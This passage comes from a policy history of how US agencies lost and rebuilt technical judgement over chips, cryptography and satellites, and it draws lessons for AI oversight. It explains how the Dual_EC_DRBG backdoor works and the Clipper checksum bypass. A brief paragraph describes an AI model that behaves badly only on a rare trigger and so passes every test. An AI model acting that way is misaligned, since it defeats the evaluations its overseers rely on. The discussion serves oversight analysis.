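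Running the factory slowly would not have solved the problem, because costs would not fall in proportion to output and engineers learn to make good chips by making a lot of them. Manufacturing takes hundreds of steps, and each has to succeed more than 99.9% of the time. With 500 steps, about 61% of chips will work if each step succeeds 99.9% of the time, but fewer than 1% will if each succeeds 99% of the time. Engineers reach the higher rate by running the factory almost continuously and tracing each fault to its cause.

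A single factory could not have made everything the Pentagon needed, because some military chips have to survive radiation and others use materials such as gallium arsenide instead of silicon. A fire or an earthquake at that one site could also have cut off the armed forces' supply.

Manufacturers told the Institute's team that the government should pool its orders, accept standard commercial processes and generally behave like any other customer. They were wary of government audits and of rules about their employees' citizenship. They also said that paying for research would not, by itself, get the Pentagon better access to their production lines. This advice serves the companies' interests, but the economics of chip production support much of it. But the National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024) notes that most attempts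 at pooling have failed, and that even an increase from 10,000 chips to 100,000 would be too small to matter to a modern manufacturer.

### VHSIC and SEMATECH

By the late 1970s commercial and military chips had diverged, and those in weapons were falling behind. The Pentagon responded in 1979 with the Very High Speed Integrated Circuit (VHSIC) programme, whose cost grew from about $200 million to nearly $1 billion. Its first phase aimed for chips five times better than the best in any laboratory. The Pentagon preferred contractors that built military electronics because it thought they were more likely to use the results.

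The Pentagon could still have chips designed to its specifications. All six companies in the first phase delivered working systems, although most were some months late. But by 1988 only one aircraft, the F-111D, was receiving the chips, because the managers of the Pentagon's own weapons programmes did not want to risk their budgets on something new and expensive.

The Pentagon also restricted commercial use of VHSIC technology to keep it from the Soviet Union, but the contractors had invested about $300 million of their own money and wanted to sell to the much larger civilian market. Intel refused to take part from the start. In 1988 it was preparing to release a processor with more than a million transistors, developed without VHSIC money. *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (Blessing, 2025) concludes that the programme produced no major advances and that its main success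 was to push American chipmakers towards long-term research.

In 1987, 14 American manufacturers formed a consortium called SEMATECH to improve their production methods, after Japanese companies had overtaken American ones in making memory chips. Robert Noyce, the co-inventor of the integrated circuit, ran it. The government contributed $100 million a year and the companies planned to contribute $150 million. American chipmaking recovered, and in 1994 SEMATECH's board decided to stop taking federal money after the 1996 financial year.

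American Affairs calls the effort largely successful. It is hard to say how much of the recovery was due to SEMATECH, because the government was also restricting Japanese imports and pressing Japan to buy American chips. The consortium helped the Pentagon indirectly by keeping its suppliers in business, but gave the Pentagon little say over what they made. Government observers had worried from the beginning that the results would not meet military specifications.

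### The National Security Agency's own factory

The National Security Agency (NSA) needed chips with secret designs, but commercial manufacturers did not want to follow its security rules or delivery schedules. So the NSA built a factory at its Maryland headquarters between 1986 and 1990, for about $125 million according to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Microelectronics Chip Manufacturing* (1995). The auditors found that the NSA was not using the factory fully and recommended that it consider making unclassified chips there too.

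By the late 1990s the NSA was advertising for customers elsewhere in government for its chip factory. Rhea reported in *NSA seeking new business for in-house CMOS wafer fab* that the factory started about 1,000 wafers a month and had raised its annual output from 350,000 chips to 450,000. The work was useful, and much of it was on old designs that commercial companies no longer wanted to make. But by 2005 the Defense Science Board considered the factory obsolete and too expensive to keep near the state of the art.

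The Pentagon had also tried to make small batches of chips cheaper to produce. From 1988 the Air Force and the Pentagon's research agency paid Texas Instruments to develop a flexible factory for this purpose, which they hoped would cost $30 million when an ordinary one cost at least $175 million. The first part of the programme ended in 1993 after spending $86 million. Two years later the Inspector General found that no part of the Pentagon had shown a need for the technology, and advised against spending more. This may have been a missed opportunity, since ten years later the Defense Science Board called for another attempt.

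### The Trusted Foundry and its sale

The NSA's own chip factory was out of date, so in 2004 it joined the Pentagon in hiring IBM to make chips for the whole government. The programme was called the Trusted Foundry, a foundry being a factory that makes chips from other companies' designs. The government paid in advance for a set amount of production each year and lost whatever it did not use. Staff who handled sensitive work had security clearances, and IBM promised to give two years' notice before retiring a manufacturing process.

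The arrangement gave the Pentagon modern chips from a secure American factory for a decade, but it also left the Pentagon with a single supplier. The Defense Microelectronics Activity, a Pentagon body, began accrediting other companies as trusted suppliers. There were 64 by August 2014, but only IBM offered leading-edge technology, according to *Trusted Defense Microelectronics* (Mak, 2015), testimony to Congress from its audit office, GAO.

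IBM then decided to leave the business. In 2015 it transferred its chip factories to GlobalFoundries, a US-based company whose main investor was an arm of the United Arab Emirates government. The US committee that reviews foreign investments approved the sale. GAO found that the Pentagon had no near-term alternative, although ten years earlier the Defense Science Board had urged it to plan further ahead. The government had the legal power to stop the sale, but blocking it would probably not have made IBM keep investing in factories it no longer wanted.

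The new owner, GlobalFoundries, kept supplying the Pentagon but decided in 2018 not to develop chips below 12 nanometres. Chipmakers label each generation in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer generations, so the Trusted Foundry could no longer guarantee the most advanced chips. In 2023 the Pentagon gave the company another ten-year contract, which allows up to $3.1 billion in spending, but the first award was only $17.3 million, according to GlobalFoundries (2023).

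### The CHIPS Act and the stake in Intel

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 was a far bigger intervention. It provided $52.7 billion for the American chip industry, including about $39 billion to subsidise factories, and added a 25% tax credit for investment. Congress wanted more chips made in the United States because Taiwan had most of the world's capacity to make advanced ones. In 2024 the Pentagon used $3 billion of the money to pay Intel for Secure Enclave, a programme meant to supply the military with leading-edge chips. In 2025 the government took a stake of about 10% in Intel.

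These measures may eventually restore an assured American supply of advanced chips. Much depends on Intel, which in April 2024 ranked last among the three companies still mass-producing advanced processors and relied on outside manufacturers for about 30% of its wafers. In 2025 the Commerce Department cancelled funding for a research centre under the programme, and GAO found that the department's plan to re-establish it lacked detail. Owning a tenth of Intel might give the government some influence over where the company builds factories, but it does not give officials the skill to evaluate chips.

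### Influence, supply and tampering

The Pentagon first lost its influence over mainstream chip design. That influence had largely gone by the late 1970s, when civilian customers bought most chips, and VHSIC did not restore it. The Pentagon kept its influence in some specialised areas where it was still the main customer, such as chips for radar and for high-radiation environments. The National Academies credit it with building a healthy group of suppliers in those areas, although the areas have shrunk as weapons rely more on ordinary digital chips.

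The Pentagon's assured supply of chips lasted much longer. Radack and colleagues wrote in 2016 that it had so far been able to get the chips it needed, despite its tiny market share. In 2018 it lost guaranteed access to the most advanced chips, but it still has American sources for older types. It needs these because weapons stay in service for decades. About two-thirds of its chip spending goes on 90 to 350 nanometre chips, which are very old by commercial standards.

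The third problem is knowing whether a chip has been tampered with. Someone at a factory could add a few hidden circuits that leak information or shut down a weapon when they receive a signal. The Defense Science Board concluded in 2005 that neither electrical testing nor taking a chip apart could reliably detect this.

Testers look for hidden circuits by feeding signals into a chip and comparing the output with what the design specifies. A chip that takes in just 64 bits at a time has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion a second would take nearly 600 years. A hidden circuit that responds to only one of those inputs would almost certainly escape notice. Real chips are even harder to test because their behaviour also depends on what is in their memory. Examining the circuits directly means finding a tiny change among tens of millions of transistors. This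 usually destroys the chip, and the next one off the line could be different.

Thorough testing became impractical because chips grew more complex, and this would have happened even if the government had still bought half of them. A chip of the 1960s had perhaps 10 to 100 logic gates, the simple switching circuits that do its calculations, so a thorough test was at least conceivable. A larger market share might have helped the Pentagon in another way, by letting it control the factories so that it didn't have to check the finished chips.

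Through the Trusted Foundry, the Pentagon tried to get that control by contract. It vetted the people and procedures that made a chip instead of relying on tests of the chip. In 1962 the Bell Report had criticised officials for checking contractors' paperwork because they could not judge their products. The Pentagon now had a better reason to look at procedures, since no available test could show whether a chip could be trusted. But vetting tied it to the few factories that would accept it, and those factories fell behind. In 2025 the Pentagon issued a rule requiring evidence-based assurance for its chips, partly to manage the risk when no trusted supplier was available.

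Somebody still has to judge that evidence. The Pentagon usually leaves custom chip design to contractors, but the National Academies recommend that it maintain modern design expertise of its own. They suggest a central group of experts whom programme managers can consult, or government design teams working inside chip companies. The teams inside companies would probably learn more, but they may also come to share their hosts' assumptions.

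Testing has a similar limit for frontier AI models as for chips. Outsiders can learn a lot about a model by testing it, but this works best for abilities they know to look for. A model that behaves badly only in response to a rare signal could pass every test, just as a chip with a hidden circuit could. An overseer worried about this would need to know how the company made the model.

### From sponsor to customer

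Kreps sees AI repeating a pattern from the history of the chip, in which the government helps launch a technology, commercial markets turn it into something everyone needs, and the government loses influence over it. The pattern fits the chip industry well. The government bought more than half of American integrated circuits until 1966, yet little more than a decade later the Pentagon was paying for the Very High Speed Integrated Circuit (VHSIC) program because the industry had turned to other customers.

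Kreps also points out that private AI companies, unlike the early chip companies, developed their frontier models without anything like the Minuteman and Apollo orders, although the government had funded decades of basic AI research. The government is their "customer rather than sponsor". Chip companies in the early 1960s needed government money to build their factories, while frontier AI companies had civilian markets and private capital from the start. Buying power is therefore likely to give the government even less influence over AI than it did over chips.

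The National Academies argue that the Pentagon might have built its own AI infrastructure if it had started around 2018, when companies were beginning to spend billions. Its research agency saw the change coming in 2017, but the Pentagon mostly studied the technology and funded small projects. The National Academies say its security rules would also have required it to make its own AI chips with 90-nanometre technology, the most advanced the Trusted Foundry offered. That figure may be wrong, since Radack and colleagues found trusted production at 32 nanometres in 2016, but even 32 nanometres was well behind the best commercial factories.

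A government has powers that ordinary customers lack, such as the export controls that Kreps says the Trump administration placed on advanced models and then partly withdrew. But these powers do not provide the technical knowledge that came with being the first buyer. The Pentagon learned how early chips failed because it was buying them and putting them into missiles. Most officials first saw frontier AI as a finished product, after its developers had found and fixed many of the early faults.

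## Cryptography, 1970s to today: losing a monopoly and rebuilding independent judgement

Cryptography is the design of methods for keeping messages secret and proving who sent them. Until the 1970s, the most advanced American methods belonged to the NSA, which protects the government's communications and intercepts other people's. Companies and universities then caught up, as industry had in computing and chips.

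The job of judging civilian cryptography went to a different agency, the National Bureau of Standards, the measurement laboratory that had lost its computing expertise in the 1950s. For decades the bureau, renamed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 1988, set the standards while the NSA employed most of the government's experts. NIST therefore relied on the judgement of an agency that also had reasons to want weak standards.

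### How the NSA lost its monopoly

A small market for commercial encryption already existed, but the best techniques were classified, according to the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996). IBM built a research group to serve the banks. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie, Martin Hellman and Ralph Merkle invented public-key cryptography, which lets two people who have never met communicate secretly over a line that others can tap. British intelligence researchers had apparently found the idea a few years earlier. Kostyuk and Landau (2022), in *Dueling over Dual_EC_DRBG*, write that the researchers' agency did not see the idea's potential and kept it secret until 1997.

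The NSA tried to slow the outsiders down. One of its employees unofficially warned a professional society that a talk by Hellman's group at Stanford could break export law, but the talk went ahead. In 1980 the NSA offered to take over all federal funding of unclassified cryptography research, which would have let it review every proposal for secrets. The White House decided the National Science Foundation should keep funding the field too. Researchers agreed to send the NSA their papers before publication, but submission was voluntary and the agency asked for only a few changes.

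### The Data Encryption Standard

In 1973 the Bureau asked for designs for a cipher to protect the government's unclassified data. It had no cryptographers on its staff. The NSA could have designed the cipher but did not want to reveal its techniques, so it evaluated other people's designs. IBM submitted a cipher based on an earlier one called Lucifer, and in 1977 a modified version became the Data Encryption Standard, or DES.

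A cipher like DES scrambles a message using a key, a string of bits that the sender and receiver share. The method can be public as long as the key is secret. An eavesdropper can always try every possible key, but each extra bit doubles the work. Lucifer's key had 128 bits and IBM wanted 64 for the standard, but DES ended up with 56. That allows about 72 million billion keys, and a 64-bit key would have allowed 256 times as many. The S-boxes, the tables that replace one group of bits with another, also changed, and nobody publicly explained the new ones.

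Outsiders could see that the shorter key weakened the cipher, but not whether the new S-boxes helped or harmed it. A table built to resist a secret method of attack looks much like one with a secret weakness, and the NSA had a motive for either. A congressional review concluded that IBM had made the changes freely, but this did not settle whether the tables were sound.

The answer came more than a decade later, when the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, a method that encrypts pairs of messages with chosen differences and tracks how those differences spread through the cipher. DES resisted it well. *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* reports that Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, then revealed that the team had known of the method in 1974. Coppersmith writes in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its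 strength against attacks* that the designers built in safeguards from the start, so that the attack needs more than a million gigabytes of chosen text.

Coppersmith's account credits IBM, while the National Research Council says that changes suggested by the NSA appear to have strengthened the cipher. Either way, the new S-boxes were an improvement. Steven Lipner, a Microsoft security specialist, says that Lucifer's original S-boxes would have left it weaker than DES against anyone who knew the method. He was writing for an outside review of NIST by its Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014).

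The critics were right about the key. An internal NSA history later confirmed that the agency had pressed for 56 bits instead of 64. In 1997 volunteers linked thousands of computers and found a DES key in 96 days, and a year later a purpose-built $250,000 machine found one in 56 hours.

The NSA had therefore helped to weaken one part of the cipher and probably to strengthen another. An agency with its own cryptographers might have accepted the tables and questioned the key length. The Bureau had none, so it could only decide how far to trust the NSA.

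### The NSA's hold over NIST

DES spread quickly through industry, and by 1986 the NSA had certified more than 400 products that used it. The NSA then announced that it would stop endorsing them after 1988 and promote classified hardware instead. This alarmed the banks, which had invested heavily in DES. Partly for this reason, Congress passed a law in 1987 in which it put NIST in charge of civilian standards but told it to draw on the NSA's technical advice.

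The two agencies worked out the details in a 1989 memorandum that, according to Kostyuk and Landau, gave the NSA more control than Congress seems to have intended. A working group with three members from each agency reviewed new techniques before the public saw them. Either agency could take a disagreement to the secretaries of defence and commerce. NIST could not act until the two secretaries had resolved it, and the defence secretary was likely to win.

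The NSA soon influenced NIST's standard for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. The NIST members of the group wanted the standard to include RSA, a method that companies already used. Raymond Kammer, a NIST director who was deeply concerned about protecting intelligence and police interests, overruled them in favour of the NSA's choice. Most companies ignored the resulting standard and went on using RSA. A standard-setter can lose influence when people doubt its judgement, even if it keeps its legal authority.

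### The Clipper chip

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that would encrypt telephone calls with DES. Officials worried that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps, so the NSA hurriedly designed an alternative. The government persuaded AT&T to switch by agreeing to buy a large number of the new devices, and announced the scheme in April 1993. Its Clipper chip used a strong NSA cipher called Skipjack, whose design was secret, but gave investigators a way in. This was known as key escrow, and it worked as follows:

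1. Each chip had a serial number and a permanent secret "unit key". Two government agencies each held one share of that key, and neither share was any use alone.
2. At the start of a call, the two telephones agreed on a new 80-bit session key.
3. The chip sent a 128-bit packet along with the call. It contained the 32-bit serial number, the session key encrypted with the unit key, and a 16-bit checksum, a short number that a receiver can use to detect errors. The chip encrypted the whole packet with a "family key" common to all such chips.
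4. The receiving chip examined the packet and would not decrypt the call unless the checksum was right.
5. Investigators with a court order recorded the call and the packet. They used the family key to read the serial number, and took the number to the two agencies for the shares. The combined shares gave them the unit key, which unlocked the session key and then the call.

The weakness was in the fourth step. The receiving chip did not have the other chip's unit key, so it could not verify that the packet contained the real session key. It could only verify the checksum, which had just 65,536 possible values.

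Matt Blaze, a young AT&T researcher, tested a card that the NSA had given him, which contained a related chip. He found that by trying about 65,000 packets, a user could find a false one that the receiving chip would accept. The call would then have Skipjack's full protection, but the packet would be useless to investigators. In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, Blaze (2011) calls this a very low barrier even for the computers of 1993.

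This counts against the idea that only the builders of a technology understand it. Blaze did not know how Skipjack worked or how the chip computed its checksum. NSA staff had described the packet in outline, and he worked out the rest by sending data to the card and watching what it accepted. But he also depended on the NSA, which supplied the card and let him publish, and on his managers, who defended the research even though it could hurt an AT&T product.

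NIST received 320 public comments on the scheme, two of them favourable, and adopted it as a voluntary standard in February 1994. NIST's members of the working group had also objected, but few outsiders knew. AT&T was the only company to make a full product with the chip.

Defenders of a policy based on secret information can always say that its critics would agree if they knew the secrets. Congress asked the National Research Council to study cryptography policy, and 13 of the 16 members of its committee received security clearances to hear the classified arguments. Those 13 concluded in 1996 that the country could debate the policy adequately without classified information. The committee recommended open discussion, no legal limits on encryption within the United States and looser export controls. Secret expertise still mattered for intelligence operations, but it did not give the people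 who held it the right to decide the policy. Questions about AI that depend on classified weapons knowledge may be an exception.

### AES: borrowing the world's cryptographers

By 1997 DES needed a successor, and after Clipper few cryptographers would have trusted one that NIST and the NSA chose in private. It was also unclear whether NIST had the technical skill to lead the work. So NIST held an open competition, asking first for comments on the rules and then for ciphers with keys of 128 bits or more.

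Fifteen teams entered full designs in NIST's competition, and only one design was purely American. Cryptographers attacked the designs in published papers and at public conferences, including one in Rome. Other experts broke Deutsche Telekom's entry almost as soon as its designers had presented it, which put it out of the running. NIST summarised the findings, narrowed the field to five, and in 2001 approved a cipher by two Belgians as the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). The NSA did not enter the competition, but later approved AES for classified data.

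A small staff could run this process because checking an attack on a cipher is much easier than discovering one, and outsiders discovered the attacks. Contestants wanted to eliminate rival designs, and academics could make their names by breaking a famous one. NIST needed enough expertise to write sensible rules, follow the arguments and weigh speed against security, but it did not need to employ the world's best cryptographers. Users abroad could check the result without trusting the US government.

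### How Dual_EC_DRBG could betray its users

A few years later NIST standardised methods for generating random numbers without holding a competition, and one of the methods almost certainly contained a back door. Encryption depends on keys that nobody can guess. A computer collects a little real randomness from physical processes, and a program called a generator stretches it into a long stream of numbers. The generator keeps a secret internal number, its state, which it updates at every step. The computer uses some of the generator's output for secret keys and sends some openly when it sets up a connection. Anyone who could work out the state from the public output could predict all the later output, including the keys.

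Dual_EC_DRBG is a generator based on an elliptic curve, whose points can be added together by a fixed rule. Adding a point *P* to itself *s* times gives the point *sP*. This is quick to compute, but nobody knows a practical way to recover *s* from *P* and *sP*. The standard specified two points, *P* and *Q*. At each step the generator used its state, *s*, to compute *sQ*, which gave the output, and *sP*, which gave the next state.

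Now suppose that somebody knows a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*. That person sees some output, reconstructs *sQ* and multiplies it by *d*:

*d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*

The result gives the generator's next state, from which the eavesdropper can compute everything the generator will produce afterwards, without ever finding *s*. The generator discards 16 bits of each output, but a computer can easily try all 65,536 possibilities.

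A suitable *d* always exists, and the risk is that somebody knows it. Anyone who chooses *P* and *Q* can easily arrange to know it. If the designers instead pick the points by a public random procedure, everyone can be confident that nobody knows *d*. The NSA supplied the points in the standard and did not explain how it had chosen them.

### How the warnings failed

NIST and the NSA developed the generator partly in a banking industry standards committee, whose drafts the public could not freely read. John Kelsey, one of the NIST authors, says in *800-90 and Dual EC DRBG* that employees of the two agencies did most of the work and that it was hard to get comments from academics. NIST had four cryptographers at the time and no expert on elliptic curves. In notes on a draft, Kelsey wrote that he had reached "the limit of my competence" and asked for help from colleagues, including "the NSA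 guys".

In October 2004 Kelsey asked Don Johnson, who had presented the generator at a NIST workshop, where *Q* came from. Johnson answered that it was in essence the public key for some random private key. He also said the NSA had rejected a more open way of choosing *Q* and had told him not to discuss that in public. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) points out that the private key would be the secret needed to predict the generator's output. Kelsey later said he had missed the significance of Johnson's answer.

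Niels Ferguson, a Microsoft cryptographer, reported the possible back door to the banking committee in 2005. The NSA replied that it had generated the points in a secure, classified way and wanted existing devices that used them to qualify for certification. NIST's compromise changed almost nothing, because it told users how to generate their own points but advised against doing so and ruled out certification for products that did. According to Project Bullrun's *The basic back door* (2014), Kelsey later said that as far as NIST knew, nobody had used other points.

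In 2006 researchers in Norway and the Netherlands showed that the generator's output was not quite random, which should have disqualified it. The simplest fix was to discard more bits from each output, which would also have made the back door impractical. The NSA said the fix was unnecessary, and NIST accepted this and published the standard that June. The next year Ferguson and Dan Shumow described the back door at a public conference. NIST told one critic it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers, and left the generator in the standard.

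In September 2013 newspapers reported that documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, described an NSA programme to weaken commercial encryption. Reporters linked the programme to this standard, and within days NIST advised against using the generator. NIST removed the generator from a draft revision of the standard in April 2014 and published the final revision in June 2015, according to Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG*.

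By then more than 50 certified products included it. Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA Security $10 million to make it the default in a widely used software toolkit. In 2012, according to Bloomberg, hackers linked to the Chinese government changed the constants in network equipment made by the American company Juniper. This turned a weakness that was supposed to help American intelligence into a back door for an adversary.

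Nobody has published the secret number, so the case against the NSA is circumstantial. Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, said in 2014 that the agency had wanted the generator for its own use and had expected nobody else to adopt something so slow and ugly. He challenged critics to choose their own constants and demonstrate the attack in practice. Bernstein and colleagues, working with other researchers, had done that. They put constants with a known secret into common encryption software and recovered the generator's state in anywhere from a few seconds to about three hours, except where they had to guess additional inputs. This shows that a back door would have worked, though not that the NSA kept the key. But George's account does not explain the payment to RSA Security or the ban on certifying other constants.

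NIST's decision would have been a mistake even if the NSA had not planted a back door. NIST staff told the 2014 reviewers that they had considered whether they believed the algorithm had a back door, when they should have asked whether to include an algorithm that could have one. NIST could have ruled out this back door by choosing new points in public, whereas the Pentagon cannot rule out tampering in its chips.

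### What the 2014 review concluded

NIST's advisory committee asked seven outside experts to examine what had happened. Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist on the panel, concluded that NIST had deferred extensively to the NSA instead of exercising independent judgement. NIST said much the same about itself. Kelsey's *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review* lists four causes: reliance on the NSA for missing expertise, an inward-looking group of editors, a committee member who championed the generator, and poor record-keeping.

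The NIST Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology recommended more technical staff, better documentation, more outside involvement and open competitions where appropriate. The committee wrote that NIST could still ask for the NSA's advice but "must be in a position to assess it and reject it when warranted". The Bell Report had recommended much the same in 1962.

Whether this was regulatory capture depends on how strictly one defines the term. NIST did not regulate the NSA, and nobody has shown that NIST's staff wanted a weak standard. Felten thought that cryptographers did not believe the staff had knowingly allowed one. Some of the staff had resisted the NSA in the 1990s and lost, which suggests a lack of authority more than capture. With Dual_EC_DRBG, however, NIST had to judge a product that the NSA supplied, and it adopted the NSA's assumptions about the product's safety, which had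 the same effect as relying on a firm with something to sell.

One government body can therefore capture another, at least in this sense. The risk may even be harder to notice, because officials have good reasons to trust colleagues who serve the same public. It matters for AI partly because the NSA now has a role in judging models. Refusing such help altogether would also be a mistake, since the NSA pointed out improvements to a different NIST standard, used to detect changes in data.

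### The repair

NIST expanded its staff from four cryptographers at the time of the approval to more than 12 by 2019. Kostyuk and Landau report that it also hosts five or six guest researchers a year, some of them sponsored by foreign governments. In its 2015 reply to the review, NIST said it had directed an extra $6 million to cryptographic work. That is far less than the price of a supercomputer, which suggests that money need not prevent a government from building a small specialist team.

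NIST also changed its procedures. It promised to publish comments on its drafts, including the NSA's, unless the law prevented this. It now identifies the NSA as the designer when the NSA contributes a method, and accepts proposed changes only in writing. It planned an appeals process, but only for complaints that it had not followed its own procedures. Kelsey thought such rules would mostly not be enough to stop another Dual_EC_DRBG, and considered independent expertise, a different relationship with the NSA and staff who expected serious attackers more important. That seems right, because NIST had received written warnings before and had not understood or acted on them.

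The largest test of the new approach concerned quantum computers. A sufficiently powerful one could break the public-key methods that protect most internet traffic, so in 2016 NIST invited replacements. It received 82 submissions and accepted 69 as complete. Public attacks then broke some of the leading candidates. In 2022 Ward Beullens, a cryptographer at IBM, broke Rainbow, a signature scheme that had reached the final round, in a weekend on a laptop. That summer Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru, of KU Leuven in Belgium, broke another candidate, SIKE, in about an hour on a single processor core. NIST had moved SIKE into a further round less than a month earlier.

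These failures show that public attempts to break proposed methods can expose fatal flaws, but that finding them can take years. NIST published the competition's first three standards in August 2024. In March 2025 it selected another method, HQC, as a backup that relies on different mathematics from the main encryption standard. A backup is sensible because no competition can prove that the winner is safe.

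### What AI lacks

NIST's competitions depended on published designs. A cipher's designers can publish everything about it because its security depends only on the key. An AI model has no such key, and publishing its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, could give away a valuable product and let anyone remove the safeguards. AI companies therefore have both commercial and safety reasons for secrecy, and a government could not simply order them to publish everything as cryptographers do.

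Contestants also had a fixed target. AES has not changed since 2001, so every year of failed attacks adds to the evidence that it is sound. The post-quantum competition took about eight years to produce its first standards, but companies often replace a frontier AI model within months. Cryptographers largely agree on what counts as a failure, such as a method that finds the key much faster than trying every possibility, whereas people disagree about which behaviour makes an AI model unacceptable, and a model may be safe for one use and dangerous in another.

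Finally, NIST had competing teams that were willing to attack one another's designs in public. The teams were competing to have their design chosen as the standard, and two people with a good idea could enter. But a frontier model costs far too much for a university team to build, and no single model is chosen as the standard. An AI company that publishes a serious flaw in a competitor's model may prompt the competitor to do the same, or draw attention to the same weakness in its own model.

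One advantage of the method may apply to AI despite these differences. A way around a model's safeguards, like an attack on a cipher, can be hard to find but easy for a small government staff to confirm. Outsiders could do much of the searching if they had access to the models and permission to publish, as Blaze had with Clipper.

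## Spacecraft and airliners, 1995 to today: technical judgement handed to the manufacturer

NIST accepted a flawed random number generator partly because it lacked the experts to judge it. The US Air Force and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), by contrast, had long employed engineers who could question a manufacturer's design. But in the 1990s the Air Force let satellite builders take over most of that work, and the satellites cost billions of dollars more than planned. In the 2010s the FAA left much of the checking of the new Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees, and 346 people died when two of the planes crashed.

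### Total system performance responsibility

After the Cold War, the budget for military and intelligence satellites fell while the number of people who relied on them grew. Officials hoped a booming commercial space market would pay for some of the research and make launches cheaper. They also began buying satellites under a policy called total system performance responsibility. The main contractor had to make the whole system work, and the government largely stopped telling it how. The contractor made the design decisions and did most of the checking. Officials called their new role "insight" instead of "oversight", meaning they could watch the work but had little power to change it.

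According to an opinion article in SpaceNews, contractors were already fitting the parts of each system together, so paying government engineers to review that work looked like a waste of scarce money. This is a fair point about any single review, since most reviews of a competent company's work find little. But cutting reviews is a bad way to save money on satellites, because a single mistake can ruin a satellite and engineers can rarely repair one after launch.

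The Defense Science Board/Air Force Scientific Advisory Board's *Acquisition of National Security Space Programs* (2003) illustrates this with arithmetic. Suppose the government plans 20 launches at $500 million each, and each has a 90% chance of success, so it should expect to lose two. If better engineering raises the chance to 95%, it should expect to lose one, and could spend an extra $25 million on every launch and still break even.

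A joint task force under A. Thomas Young, a former president of the aerospace company Martin Marietta, found that the reforms had almost eliminated systems engineering inside government. Systems engineers work out whether a new requirement is worth its cost and whether a contractor's plan is likely to succeed. At the Space and Missile Systems Center, which bought the Air Force's satellites, the authorised number of officers in engineering and management fell from 1,428 in 1992 to 856 in 2003. The center lost a larger share of its senior officers, with 62% fewer colonels and lieutenant colonels, while posts for lieutenants, the most junior officers, rose from 76 to 315. Capable people left because they saw that they no longer had the authority to make a programme succeed.

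### SBIRS and the Future Imagery Architecture

In 1996 the Pentagon started the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS) to replace its older missile-warning satellites, which detect the heat of a launch. Lockheed Martin won the contract for the main part, SBIRS High. The Air Force expected it to be in service by 2004, according to GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2003), but in autumn 2001 the Pentagon found that the cost could grow by $2 billion.

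The price had been unrealistic from the start. Lockheed Martin bid $1.6 billion, although another estimate put the most probable cost at $2.4 billion, and the Air Force awarded the contract at $2.1 billion. By early 2002, estimates of the total ranged from $5.1 billion to $6.2 billion.

Low bids were normal in this market. The task force gives the example of a programme that needs $5 billion for an 80% chance of staying within budget. The Air Force usually budgeted for a 50% chance, or about $3.75 billion in this case. A company trying to win the contract might bid $2.5 billion, so if officials use the bid as their budget, they can expect the cost to double. Independent estimates were meant to prevent this but had proved ineffective. Later figures for SBIRS High were more than double the $2.4 billion estimate, partly because the satellites' users kept adding requirements.

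Somebody in government should have resisted those additions, but the Air Force had left the management of requirements to the contractor. Young's group called SBIRS High a case study in "how not to execute a space program". The programme had 18 essential performance targets, although experience suggested that more than four or five would leave managers too little room for compromise. It also went through four government managers and four industry managers.

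The Future Imagery Architecture, a planned fleet of smaller and more numerous spy satellites, did worse. The government began it in 1998 and chose Boeing, the low bidder. According to SpaceNews, Alden Munson, a senior US intelligence official, said in 2008 that the government had handed over much of its systems engineering and programme management. The task force found the programme underfunded and technically flawed, and its testing plans so weak that the satellites might not have worked. It still thought more money and a new schedule could save the programme. The Pentagon added about $4 billion, but the government cancelled the photographic satellites in 2005. StrategyPage's *Space* (2008) puts the loss at more than $10 billion, a figure that outsiders cannot easily check because the programme was secret.

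Young's group blamed lost expertise, but also shrinking budgets, growing requirements and poor management by the contractors. The budget for another programme, a communications satellite, grew by more than $1 billion in 18 months, and new requirements accounted for two-thirds of the increase. These causes were linked to the lost expertise, because a strong engineering staff might have spotted an implausible bid or explained what an extra requirement would cost. Expertise alone would not have been enough, though. Some government and contractor staff recognised problems but did not report them to senior officials, because they thought their superiors did not want to know.

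The task force had conflicting interests. Martin Marietta had become part of Lockheed Martin, which was building SBIRS. Two members were executives of the Aerospace Corporation, the Air Force's non-profit engineering adviser, so the group's recommendation to make fuller use of such advisers deserves somewhat less weight. The main finding does not depend on that recommendation, and the group also criticised the companies' leadership on both programmes.

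### Rebuilding the government's engineering staff

The task force wanted the government to resume hiring and training its own systems engineers, keep programme managers in their jobs for at least four years, and give them authority to refuse new requirements. It also wanted budgets based on realistic costs, and severe penalties for anyone who suppressed bad news. It warned that the government had lost experienced managers over many years and that correcting this would also take many years.

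The same group checked on progress in August 2004. Jablonski's *Report shows space programs improving*, published by the Air Force's own news service, reported that cultural change was under way. FlightGlobal's *Task force slams inefficient budgeting, poor decisions and lack of co-ordination* focused more on the problems that remained. GAO later reported that the cost of SBIRS High had more than doubled and was still rising. In 2006 Lieutenant General Michael Hamel, who ran the Space and Missile Systems Center, said the programme had "genetic defects" from its beginning. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, he thought the Air Force and the Pentagon had become mere "buyers in the marketplace" instead of taking an active part in design.

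The first dedicated SBIRS satellite reached orbit in 2011, about seven years after the Air Force had hoped to have the system working. Defense Industry Daily's *Budget Busters* puts the cost overruns at around 400%. The rebuilding may have helped to save SBIRS, but it came too late to keep costs down, because many design decisions dated from the years when the government had stopped checking. A government that cuts its technical staff can save money immediately, but the costs may not appear until years later, when the people who made the cuts have moved on.

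### How Boeing's employees certify Boeing's aircraft

The FAA approves airliners but does not buy them. US law lets it delegate parts of this work to qualified private people. Under a scheme called Organization Designation Authorization, it delegates to a unit inside the manufacturer. Approval of a design works roughly as follows:

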